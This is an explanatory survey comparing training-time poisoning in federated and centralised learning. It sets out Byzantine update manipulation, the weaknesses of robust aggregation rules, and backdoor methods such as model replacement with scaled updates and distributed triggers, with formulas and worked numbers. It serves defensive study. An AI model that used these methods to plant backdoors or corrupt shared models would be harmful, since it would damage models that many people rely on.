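# Attacks on model training: federated and centralised learning compared

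## The two ways of training and what an attacker can reach in each

An attack on model training corrupts a machine-learning model while it is still learning, so the damage affects everyone who later uses it. Other attacks trick a finished model with a misleading input but leave the model itself unchanged. How far an attacker gets depends on who holds the training data and who computes with it. In centralised training, one operator holds the data and controls every machine that computes changes to the model. In federated learning, which researchers at Google introduced in 2016, participants called clients (phones, hospitals, banks) keep their data and train the model on it locally. They send a central server only the resulting changes, called updates.

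### Training under one owner

Both settings rely on gradient descent. A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, written w. A loss function scores how far the outputs fall from the right answers on the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss rises, so subtracting a small multiple of the gradient lowers the loss a little:

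w ← w − η∇f(w)

Here f(w) is the average loss over the examples, ∇f(w) is its gradient, and the learning rate η is a small positive number. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, each example contributes a small part of the change in the weights. Anyone who controls what an example contains, or what gradient a machine reports, therefore has some influence over the final weights.

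A large language model is trained in several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI trained a model with 32 billion weights. The model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors. Pretraining, on some 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) of general text, took up most of that time. Shorter stages followed on selected mathematics, code and long documents. The institute then fine-tuned the model, meaning it trained the model further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, to make it reason and follow instructions.

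Although the cluster served one owner, the training data came from many people. The pretraining mix included crawled web pages, public code from GitHub, Wikipedia and scientific PDFs. The institute's crawler fetched 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million survived filtering. Ettinger and colleagues describe filters for these PDFs that screen for language, spam, duplicates, personal information and pages full of tables or digits. These filters target poor or private text rather than text written to plant a behaviour. The pipeline also repeats the web pages with the best quality scores up to seven times. The corpus in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is larger still, at more than 32 trillion tokens, and also includes web pages.

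Centralised training can use many machines. Each processor in a cluster works on its own share of the examples, and the cluster combines the results. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that, unlike in federated learning, the operator can shuffle and rebalance the data at will, and any machine can read any part of it.

### A federated round

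Federated training proceeds in rounds. In the template that Avent and colleagues give, a round has five steps.

1. Selection: the server picks a random set of clients from those currently eligible. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Broadcast: each selected client downloads the current weights, wₜ, and a training program.
3. Local training: client k runs gradient descent on its own nₖ examples, starting from wₜ. The difference between the weights it ends with and wₜ is its update, Δₖ.
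4. Aggregation: the server collects the updates and combines them. It may leave out clients that are slow to answer.
5. Model update: the server changes the shared weights accordingly, and the next round begins.

The standard rule for the last two steps is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It can be written as

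wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

where t numbers the round, the sum runs over the selected clients and n is the total number of examples that those clients hold. A client with twice as many examples thus counts twice as much. Suppose three clients hold 100, 100 and 200 examples, and their updates to one particular weight are +0.4, +0.4 and −0.2. The weighted mean is +0.1. If the third client sent −2 instead, the weight would fall by 0.8, whatever the other two had learned.

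FedAvg is closely related to ordinary gradient descent. If every client takes a single step on all its data, then Δₖ = −ηgₖ, where gₖ is the gradient on client k's examples, and the weighted mean of these updates equals the step a single operator would take if it held all the examples. FedAvg also lets clients take many local steps before they report, which McMahan and colleagues found cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. It remains the most widely used aggregation rule, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025).

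Federated learning is vulnerable because the server has to trust what clients send. It receives Δₖ but not the examples behind it, so it cannot repeat the client's calculation. The client normally reports the count nₖ itself, too. The formula also does not cap the size of an update, though a server can replace the plain mean with a robust aggregation rule that limits the influence of outliers.

### Many devices or a few institutions

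Federated learning comes in two forms that give an attacker very different prospects. One is cross-device learning, which uses phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at between a million and ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in any one round. Google, Apple and Meta have built such systems for production use. The models are small by current standards. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Federated Learning in Practice* that these systems could reliably train models with millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than the larger Olmo 3 model has.

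A single phone seldom takes part in federated training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google trained a Japanese language model for its Android keyboard, Gboard, over 3,000 rounds and 38 days, with 6,500 phones a round. Some 35.5 million phones were available at some point, and 8.5 million of them contributed, a little over twice each on average. An attacker with one phone would most likely never have taken part, although the server favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours.

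Google has since put a different design into production. Daly and colleagues describe a system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload them once, and programs on the server compute the gradients inside sealed hardware that the operator cannot look into. Google still calls this federated learning, because it defines the term by privacy rather than by where the computing happens. Under the definition used here it is a hybrid, since the data leave the phone. The design is meant to protect privacy, but it also affects poisoning. A phone's owner can no longer falsify its update, because the phone doesn't compute one, but could presumably still feed it false data.

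Cross-silo learning joins a few institutions, typically between 2 and 100 and usually hospitals or banks, that cannot or will not pool their records. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects and found that adoption was still limited, with trust between the parties among the obstacles. The server knows each institution by name, and most take part in every round. Joining a hospital consortium is harder for an attacker than buying a phone to join a cross-device system, but gives the attacker far more influence. According to Avent and colleagues, one dishonest client may be insignificant in a cross-device system and have an enormous effect in a cross-silo one.

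Both forms must handle data heterogeneity, the differences between honest clients' data. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish differences in labels, in features and in quantity. One hospital may see mostly elderly patients, another may use an unusual scanner, and a third may be very small. In centralised training, the operator can even out these differences by shuffling the pooled data. In federated learning they remain, and McMahan and colleagues note that one client's loss may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over everyone's data. Honest updates then point in different directions, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack.

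Many systems also hide individual updates, since an update can reveal the data behind it. An update from a keyboard model, for example, may show which words its owner has typed. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, do this with random masks that cancel when added together. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. The first two agree on a secret number, 20, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The first and third do the same with 3, and the second and third with 11. The clients then send 28, −2 and −5, which add up to 21, the sum of the original numbers. The full protocol draws the masks at random from a fixed range and uses arithmetic that wraps around at the end of that range, so each masked value looks like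 noise. It also splits the secrets among the clients, so that the server can still recover the sum when up to a third of them drop out.

Google has used secure aggregation to train Gboard models, as Daly and colleagues reported in 2024. Bonawitz and colleagues focused on the threat of a prying server. Their analysis assumes that clients follow the protocol honestly, and masking hides false updates as well as true ones.

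### Four attacks that overlap

An attacker can corrupt training through data poisoning or model poisoning. Data poisoning corrupts the examples, while the training procedure itself runs correctly. Model poisoning corrupts the update, which then need not come from any data. A client in federated learning can do both. It can also watch the shared model change, set its own learning rate and number of passes, and coordinate with other clients, as Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) set out in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. Someone who only supplies data to a centralised run is worse placed. Avent and colleagues note that such a supplier must often choose the poisoned data before training begins, whereas a client that takes part repeatedly can adapt during training. An attacker who takes control of the central server can alter the weights directly, but this danger is much the same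 in both settings.

Four terms recur in discussions of these attacks.

A Byzantine client can send the server anything and can coordinate with others. The term comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that can fail in any way. Avent and colleagues treat Byzantine attacks mainly as the worst case of an untargeted attack, which aims to lower the model's overall accuracy, but an attacker could use the same freedom just as well for a more selective goal.

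Gradient manipulation means choosing or altering the gradient used to update the model. The attacker may do this directly, by changing the gradient values a machine sends, or indirectly, by crafting examples that produce the desired gradient when an uncompromised machine trains on them.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars so that the model learns to label them as birds. The finished model labels ordinary pictures well but mislabels those with the mark. The trigger can also be a natural feature, such as the green paint itself, so nobody has to alter the pictures given to the finished model.

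A fine-tuning attack enters when an already trained model is trained further. The attacker need not have had any access to the original training.

These four terms describe different aspects of an attack, so several can apply to the same one. "Byzantine" describes the attacker's power, "gradient manipulation" the means, "backdoor" the goal and "fine-tuning" the point of entry. For example, some hospitals might jointly fine-tune a diagnostic model, and two of them might collude to send invented updates that make the model overlook tumours on any scan with a certain mark. All four terms apply to this attack. If a stranger plants trigger phrases on web pages that a developer later uses for pretraining, the result is a backdoor created through data poisoning, with no Byzantine client and no fine-tuning attack.

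What the attacker must control differs by setting:

| Attack | Centralised training | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine client | One or more of the operator's own machines, through a break-in or an insider (there are no outside clients) | One or more clients, which the attacker may simply own |
| Gradient manipulation | Examples built to produce the gradient; to alter it directly, the operator's machines or training code | A client's outgoing update, or only the data on which it trains |
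| Backdoor | Some of the data that the operator collects, such as public web pages | The data or updates of clients that the server selects often enough for the behaviour to take hold |
| Fine-tuning attack | Some of the fine-tuning examples, or the fine-tuning job itself | One or more clients in a federated fine-tuning run, or their data |

### Measures of damage

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the model labels 900 of 1,000 triggered pictures of green cars as birds, the rate is 90 per cent. The rate means little unless it is compared with that of a model that has not been attacked, which also makes some of the same mistakes. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A successful backdoor combines a high attack success rate with nearly unchanged clean accuracy, so a routine accuracy test can miss it.

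The natural measure of an untargeted attack is accuracy loss, which is the accuracy of a model trained without the attack minus the accuracy of a model trained in the same way under attack. If accuracy falls from 94 to 84 per cent, the loss is ten percentage points.

Poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has corrupted. Even a tiny rate can be a lot of text in a large corpus. For example, 0.001 per cent of 5.5 trillion tokens is 55 million tokens. Experiments on federated learning often give the share of clients the attacker controls instead. The two figures are not interchangeable, because a tenth of the clients may hold much more or much less than a tenth of the data, and a Byzantine client needs no data. The number of devices also matters. An attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of phones would have an average of 6.5 of them in a randomly drawn round of 6,500.

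Some consider federated learning the more exposed setting, because clients produce their own updates and the server cannot check them against the data. Other researchers argue, however, that deployed federated systems are hard to poison, because an attacker is unlikely to control more than a small fraction of the devices and each device rarely takes part. Others consider centralised training more exposed, because its data come from anywhere and an attacker may only need to publish something that the operator will collect.

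## The case that federated learning is more exposed: false updates

Researchers in Byzantine machine learning study how much harm a few false updates can do when a federated server cannot check the updates it receives. The harm depends on how the server combines the updates, and the standard method, a weighted mean, offers no protection.

### One client can set the mean

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, asked how well gradient descent works when up to f of its n workers are Byzantine. Their preprint, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), proves that a single Byzantine worker can defeat any server that combines the updates linearly, which means multiplying each update by a fixed weight and adding up the results. FedAvg does this, weighting each client's update by that client's share of the examples.

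The reason takes one line of algebra. Let the server compute λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ, where gᵢ is the update from client i and λᵢ its weight. Suppose client n knows the other updates and wants the result to equal some vector U. It sends

gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and every other client's contribution cancels. For a plain mean, where each weight is 1/n, the formula becomes

gₙ = nU − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁)

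Suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight. Nine honest clients send the gradients 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, which add up to 9 and have a mean of 1. The tenth client wants the mean of all ten to be −5, so it sends 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59. The server averages the ten numbers, gets −5, and moves the weight in the wrong direction, five times as far as the honest mean would have moved it. In a model with millions of weights, the client can do this for each weight separately and so choose the whole step, and it could even replace the shared model with one that contains a backdoor.

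A malicious client can get close to the mean it wants without knowing the other updates. If it sends −50, the mean is −4.1 instead of −5. It can get closer because the server sends out the new model every round, and the change since the last round shows roughly what the honest clients have been sending.

Secure aggregation makes the problem harder to fix, because the server sees only the sum of the updates and can't use any rule that needs them individually. It has to use a linear rule, which a single client can control.

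*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a company might want to make a competitor's model useless. Partners in a consortium can be competitors too. *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) points out that a saboteur normally ends up with a spoiled model as well, and presents an attack that avoids this. Each malicious client uploads false updates but keeps a private model, which it combines with what it learns from the shared one. In the experiments, the attackers' own models ended up more accurate than the model everyone else received.

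### Rules that withstand a wild value

For a server that does see individual updates, three simple robust aggregation rules recur in the literature.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one update and discards the rest. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. It then picks the update with the lowest total. With ten clients (n) and one suspected attacker (f), each update has seven neighbours. In the example, 0.9 has the lowest score, 0.46, so the server uses it. The next lowest score is 0.50, for 1.0, while the false value of −59 scores about 25,000. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* proves that training with Krum converges if 2f + 2 < n, which allows up to three attackers among ten clients. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

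The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each model weight separately. With an even number of clients, it averages the middle two values, here 0.9 and 1.0, to get 0.95.

The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. It drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the others. If the server drops one value from each end, it removes −59 and 1.6, and the remaining eight average 0.925.

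All three results are close to the honest mean of 1, so one extreme value no longer does much harm. However, *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks and defences with a benchmark called FLPoison, lists all three rules as designed for clients that hold equal amounts of similar data. Honest updates cluster tightly enough for a false one to stand out only when clients hold such data.

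### Lies inside the honest spread

If the tenth client sends 0.5 instead of −59, the median is still 0.95 and the trimmed mean is still 0.925. Under these two rules, an extreme false value has no more effect than one at the edge of the honest range, so the attacker may as well send 0.5, which an honest client has also sent.

Several attackers can do more if they agree on a value to send. Suppose three of the ten clients are attackers and all send 0.5, while the seven honest clients send 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, again with a mean of 1. The server expects up to three attackers, so Krum compares each update with its five nearest neighbours, and the trimmed mean drops the three lowest and three highest values.

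| Rule | Nine honest clients, one sends −59 | Seven honest clients, three send 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −5 | 0.85 |
| Krum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.925 | 0.75 |

Krum does worst in the second case. The false updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero, and Krum selects one of them because it favours updates with close neighbours. The plain mean does best because it still counts the honest values at the high end, which the trimmed mean discards. Protecting against extreme values therefore makes the result less accurate when the false values are modest.

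One such shift is small, but it can recur in every round. The random errors in honest updates partly cancel, so their total over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T. Shifts that always point the same way add up in proportion to T. If the random error in each round's result is 0.1 and the false shift is 0.05, the shift is half the size of the error after one round. After 100 rounds, the errors total about 1 and the shifts total 5.

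Gradient descent corrects some of this, because honest gradients grow larger and point back when the model drifts off course. The correction is weakest late in training, when the average honest gradient approaches zero but clients still differ from one another. If honest updates average 0.05, a shift of −0.1 reverses the sign and the model starts to get worse. Most robust rules guarantee only that their output lies close to the true mean gradient, and when that gradient is short, a vector can be close to it and still point the other way. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, called inner product manipulation.

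Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published the best-known attack of this modest kind in 2019 as *A Little Is Enough*. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest updates for each weight, and has every malicious client send μ − zσ. The attacker chooses z so that a few honest updates are still further from the mean than the false value. The clients that sent them form a majority together with the attackers, which pulls the median towards the false value. The largest z the formula allows depends on how many clients there are and how many of them are malicious. It is only about 0.16 with four attackers among 20 clients, but 1.43 with 24 among 50.

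Fang and colleagues designed attacks against the aggregation rules themselves. Each round, the attacker works out which way the model would move without interference, then looks for false updates that push it as far as possible the other way and still get past the rule. They considered attackers who know the rule and attackers who have to guess it. They also considered attackers with full knowledge, who see every client's data and model, and attackers with partial knowledge, who see only those of the clients they control. Full knowledge is unrealistic in federated learning, and they used it to estimate an upper limit on the threat. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack raised the error rate of a network trained with Krum from 0.11 to 0.75. This result does not contradict the theoretical guarantees, which leave out constant factors that can be large in practice.

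In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed two attacks that do not require the attacker to know the rule. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, Min-Max makes the false update as harmful as possible while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The largest and smallest of the nine honest gradients above are 1.1 apart, so the lowest value Min-Max permits is 0.5. Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances in the same way.

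Both attacks can do more damage when honest clients' updates differ. Zhang and colleagues measured this by giving clients either evenly mixed data or data with skewed proportions of each class. With one local step per round on MNIST, accuracy under Min-Sum averaged 87.9 per cent across the defences they tested when the data were evenly mixed, and 26.0 per cent when they were skewed. Without an attack, the figures were 96.9 and 93.7. Skew made much less difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the attack lowered accuracy by about 8 points on mixed data and 12 on skewed data.

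### Momentum as an answer

A rule that looks at each round in isolation has trouble telling a small steady shift from noise. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi therefore argued in 2021 that the server must use the history of training. In their method, worker momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ

Here gₜ is the client's gradient in round t, mₜ is what it sends, and β is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.9. Averaging reduces random noise but keeps whatever stays the same from round to round. If the noise is independent between rounds, its variance eventually falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original value. For β = 0.9, the variance falls to about 5 per cent and the standard deviation to 23 per cent. The honest updates are then more than four times closer together, so a false update that must resemble them to avoid detection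 can do correspondingly less damage.

The server combines these averages by centred clipping, which moves any average more than a set distance τ from the previous round's result to exactly that distance. Suppose the previous result was 1.0 and τ is 0.6, just enough to leave all nine honest gradients in the example unchanged. The server treats −59 as 0.4, and the new result is 0.94. If momentum narrows the honest spread to 23 per cent of its former width, τ can shrink to about 0.14, and the false client moves the result by 0.014 instead of 0.06.

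This works well against noise but less well against real differences between clients. A hospital with mostly elderly patients sends unusual gradients in every round, and averaging does not remove the difference. Clients also need to take part often enough to build up an average, and most phones in Google's Gboard run did not.

FLPoison suggests that centred clipping has a modest benefit. Across eight untargeted attacks on MNIST, average accuracy was 66.8 per cent with centred clipping and 62.4 per cent with the plain mean. With one local step per round, centred clipping reached 73.2 per cent on evenly mixed data and 46.8 per cent on skewed data.

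Attackers can also exploit the history of training. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) reports that many earlier attacks recompute the direction of their false updates every round, so the updates partly cancel out. Its attack, PoisonedFL, keeps the same direction throughout training and needs no information about honest clients, only the models that the server sends to everyone.

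### Measured damage

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. Eight of the attacks were untargeted manipulations of the update. Every client took part in every round, as in a small consortium. They trained a small network on MNIST with 50 clients, and a larger one on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The results below are averages over the eight untargeted attacks, two training algorithms, and mixed and skewed data. They report accuracy without an attack only as an average over all defences, so the accuracy losses are approximate.

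| Rule | MNIST accuracy (%) | Points lost | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, average of all defences | 95.1 | – | 71.2 | – |
| Plain mean | 62.4 | 33 | 57.2 | 14 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 37 | 60.2 | 11 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 38 | 64.6 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 36 | 61.8 | 9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 23 | 68.8 | 2 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 3 | 72.0 | none |

On MNIST, Krum and the trimmed mean did slightly worse than no defence. The example with three colluding clients shows how that can happen. The benchmark used fixed attacks of limited strength, and an attacker who knew that the server took a plain mean could have sent far more extreme updates, so the result doesn't show that the plain mean is safer.

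The same results also suggest that subtle attacks are not always the most dangerous. On CIFAR-10, random noise reduced average accuracy to 50.3 per cent and updates with their signs reversed reduced it to 54.2, although neither attack requires any knowledge of other clients. Average accuracy was 65.7 per cent under Min-Max, which uses the honest updates in this benchmark, and 70.1 under *A Little Is Enough*, close to the figure without an attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect of *A Little Is Enough* to a z that was too small, which is consistent with the value of 0.16 for four attackers among 20. However, the averages include weak defences, and Zhang and colleagues note that rules such as Krum and the median are effective against the crude attacks.

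In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50. Accuracy fell by a further 35 per cent under sign reversal, 31 per cent under the attack by Fang and colleagues, and 15 per cent under random noise.

All the subtle attacks so far assume that malicious clients share information. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) presents an attack, also called XFED, that doesn't require this. It runs separately on each compromised device and uses only that device's data and the models the server sends out. It computes an honest update and then shifts it in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the shift on how much the shared model has typically changed between rounds. Once training has settled, that distance is similar to the distance between honest updates, so the attacker can use it to estimate roughly how large a shift the server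 will accept.

Mouri and colleagues compared XFED with earlier attacks, each time with 20 per cent of clients malicious. They report accuracy loss, averaged over the last tenth of the rounds. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with 50 clients. Without an attack, accuracy was between 80 and 87 per cent under these four rules. The MPAF attack adds fake clients that pull the shared model towards a bad one that the attacker has picked in advance.

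| Attack | Assumed knowledge | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | Updates of all compromised clients | 39 | 19 | 39 | 22 |
| Min-Max | Updates of all compromised clients | 22 | 20 | 16 | 21 |
| Min-Sum | Updates of all compromised clients | 24 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Fang and colleagues | The same, plus the server's rule | 72 | 35 | 52 | 13 |
| MPAF | Shared models only | 77 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
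| PoisonedFL | Shared models only | 62 | 38 | 51 | 3 |
| XFED | Shared models and the device's own data | 77 | 26 | 51 | 22 |

Under the mean, accuracy fell 77 points to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. The robust rules prevented total failure, but a model that loses 20 to 50 points is still of little use. On MNIST, with 100 clients, XFED lowered accuracy by 81 points under the mean and by 12 to 15 points under the other three rules.

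Having more clients did not by itself reduce the damage. On Purchase-100, a set of customer records, XFED caused losses of 36 points under the median and 17 under Multi-Krum with 100 clients. In a simulated cross-device system with 10,000 clients, the losses rose to 45 and 40. However, attackers made up 20 per cent of clients in both tests, which would mean 200,000 devices in a real system with a million.

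In *XFED*, an attacker that relied only on the current model did about as well as attackers with much more information. This is the paper's most important result for the argument about exposure, because federated learning can't withhold the current model from clients, who must have it to train it.

The two studies disagree about Multi-Krum. Mouri and colleagues recommend it when fewer than 20 per cent of clients are malicious and the server has no trusted data, but in FLPoison it did worse than the plain mean on MNIST. Some of the difference comes from the data. Mouri and colleagues gave their MNIST clients evenly mixed data, while FLPoison also tested skewed data, where Multi-Krum's accuracy was only 46 to 47 per cent, compared with 66 to 70 per cent on evenly mixed data. FLPoison also lets several attacks use the honest clients' updates, which may explain some of the rest.

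FLTrust was the defence that held up best in both studies. The server keeps a small clean dataset, computes its own update from it each round, and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. With 100 clean examples on the server, XFED lowered accuracy by 7 points on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. The clean examples have to be representative, however. On Purchase-100, accuracy dropped from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent when some classes were heavily over-represented among them. Mouri and colleagues also object that federated learning is supposed to work without any client data on the server. FLTrust thus gives the server a little of the data that a central operator has in full and can use to check an update.

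### The same arithmetic in one operator's cluster

Centralised training on many processors also averages gradients, and false gradients can distort the mean just as easily there. Blanchard and colleagues wrote about distributed training in general, and they list software bugs and network delays as well as attackers among the possible causes of false gradients. In a cluster that one operator controls, a fault is a more likely cause than an attacker.

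The most troublesome hardware faults cause silent data corruption, in which a defective or worn processor returns a wrong number and reports no error. The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, changing the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Averaging over 1,024 processors still leaves an error of more than 10³⁵, enough to ruin the model in a single step. Changing the lowest bit of 0.5 instead alters it by less than a ten-millionth. The extreme error is easy to spot and the tiny one is harmless, but errors in between could degrade a model without anyone noticing.

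Even so, a faulty processor is a much weaker threat than a Byzantine client. The modest attacks succeed because several clients push in the same harmful direction for hundreds of rounds. A defective chip may well repeat its error, but the error would point in the most damaging direction only by chance, and other chips would not push the same way.

The operator also has better ways to respond. It can shuffle the data so that honest gradients differ only through random sampling, which is when robust rules and momentum work best. It can restore a copy of the model saved before the fault. Because any machine can read any of the data, the operator can also run the same batch on a second processor and compare the two gradients. A federated server cannot make this check, which would also catch an intruder who had taken over one machine and sent −59.

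## The case that federated learning is more exposed: backdoors planted by clients

Planting a backdoor is harder than making a model less accurate. The shared model must stay accurate on clean inputs, or someone will notice that something is wrong. The hidden behaviour must also survive averaging in the round when the malicious client takes part, and the honest training that follows.

### How averaging dilutes a backdoor

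The simplest way for a client to plant a backdoor is to mislabel some of its own examples and then train as usual. Its update then contains the backdoor, but FedAvg multiplies the update by the client's share of the examples. If ten clients hold equal amounts of data, only a tenth of the change reaches the shared model, which is usually too little to alter a prediction. In later rounds, honest clients train on correctly labelled data, and their updates tend to undo what remains of the backdoor.

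Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tried this with one malicious client among ten. They gave that client 1,000 copies of a single mislabelled picture from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. The attack failed completely, though they note that about 50 poisoned examples had been enough in earlier work on centralised training. Averaging therefore gives federated learning some protection against poisoned data, but a client can get round it by changing the update itself.

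In *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips*, Vuillod, Hector and colleagues (2026) found the same dilution when they planted a backdoor by flipping individual bits in one client's model. With five clients in each round, the backdoor did not work until they multiplied the changes by five.

### Model replacement

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack called model replacement. A malicious client trains a model that does the ordinary task well but also contains a backdoor. The client then sends an update large enough to replace the shared model with its own.

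The size of that update follows from the same algebra that lets one Byzantine client set the mean, with a working model as the target. Let X be the weights of the backdoored model and let client m be the malicious one. Write H for everything that the honest clients contribute in the round, which is the sum of (nₖ / n) Δₖ over all clients except m. For FedAvg to produce X, the malicious update must be

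Δₘ = (n / nₘ) (X − wₜ − H)

The client does not know H. Late in training, however, the honest updates are small and point in different directions, so they nearly cancel and H is close to zero. The client can then leave H out:

Δₘ ≈ (n / nₘ) (X − wₜ)

The scaling factor is n / nₘ, the inverse of the client's share of the examples. For ten clients with equal amounts of data, it is 10. Suppose one weight is 2.00 in the shared model and 2.30 in the backdoored one. An unscaled update of +0.30 would move the shared weight only to 2.03. If the client sends +3.00 instead, the server divides it by ten and the weight becomes 2.30. If the nine honest clients also send +0.02 each, the result is 2.318, still close to the attacker's target.

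Model replacement works less well early in training, when honest clients are still making large changes to most of the weights. Secure aggregation would hide the attacker's oversized update from the server.

### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack in 2018 on two models that are tiny by current standards. The first was an image model with 2.7 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. It had 100 clients, and the server picked ten per round. The attacker wanted it to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. The second model had 10 million weights and predicted the next word in Reddit posts. It had 83,293 clients, each representing one Reddit user, and the server picked 100 per round. The attacker wanted it to end a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

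The scaling factor was 100 in both cases. On the image task, this was larger than the number of clients in a round, which was ten, because the server applied only a tenth of the mean update each time. The attack did not depend on the exact value, and somewhat smaller factors also gave high success rates on the word task.

One malicious client raised the attack success rate to almost 100 per cent on both tasks in one round, with no loss of clean accuracy. The rate then declined gradually, although on the image task it first dropped and recovered. Poisoned data without scaling had no effect in a single round.

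An attacker with several clients could repeat the attack whenever the server picked one of them. On images, an attacker who used model replacement with 1 per cent of the clients did as well as one who controlled 20 per cent and only poisoned data. On next-word prediction, model replacement reached an average success rate of 50 per cent with 0.01 per cent of the clients, or about eight. Data poisoning would need at least 50 times as many clients to match this. The paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction but as 2.5 per cent of clients, or about 2,000, in its results.

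These tests favoured the attacker in some ways. Only the attacker held pictures with the chosen feature, so no honest client could correct the mistake directly. The success rate on images was also measured on rotated and cropped copies of just three pictures that the attacker had not trained on. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor fades faster when honest clients hold similar data. Backdoors tied to common phrases faded sooner than those tied to rare ones, and backdoors planted early in training faded sooner than those planted late.

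### Boosting only the malicious part

Model replacement enlarges the whole update, including the part that comes from ordinary training. Bhagoji and colleagues enlarge only the malicious part. Their client minimises a sum of three terms:

λ · (loss on the attacker's chosen inputs) + (loss on ordinary data) + ρ · (distance from the other clients' last average update)

Here λ is the boost, which makes up for the averaging and was set to 10 in the tests with ten clients. The last two terms keep the update accurate and unremarkable, and ρ sets how closely it must resemble an honest one. In a refined version, the client alternates between the malicious goal and the other two, which hides the update better.

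Bhagoji and colleagues tested a narrower attack than a backdoor, which they call targeted model poisoning. The attacker makes the finished model misclassify particular inputs they have picked, with no general trigger. In most of the tests, the attacker aimed to make the model label one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. A single malicious client achieved this within a few rounds, and the model still reached good accuracy on everything else.

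The two groups worked at the same time and criticised each other's methods. Bhagoji and colleagues objected that model replacement fails before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that the boosted attack makes the model forget quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round, as the malicious client did in the ten-client tests. Each objection matters for a different kind of system. A hospital in a small consortium takes part in every round, whereas a phone that the server picks once would need an attack that works in a single round.

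Robust aggregation gave little protection in these tests. Krum does not average updates, so the attacker does not have to overcome dilution. Krum selected the malicious client's update in 26 of 40 rounds with a boost of only 2. Against the coordinate-wise median, the client needed no boost.

### Backdoors that honest training does not erase

Later work looked for backdoors that are harder to notice or that last longer once the attacker has left.

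*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), short for distributed backdoor attack, splits the trigger among several malicious clients. If the full trigger is four small bars in the corner of a picture, each of four clients trains on pictures with just one bar. No client trains on the full pattern, but the averaged model responds to it more strongly than to any single bar. Each client's update is also closer to honest updates than if the client had trained on the whole trigger.

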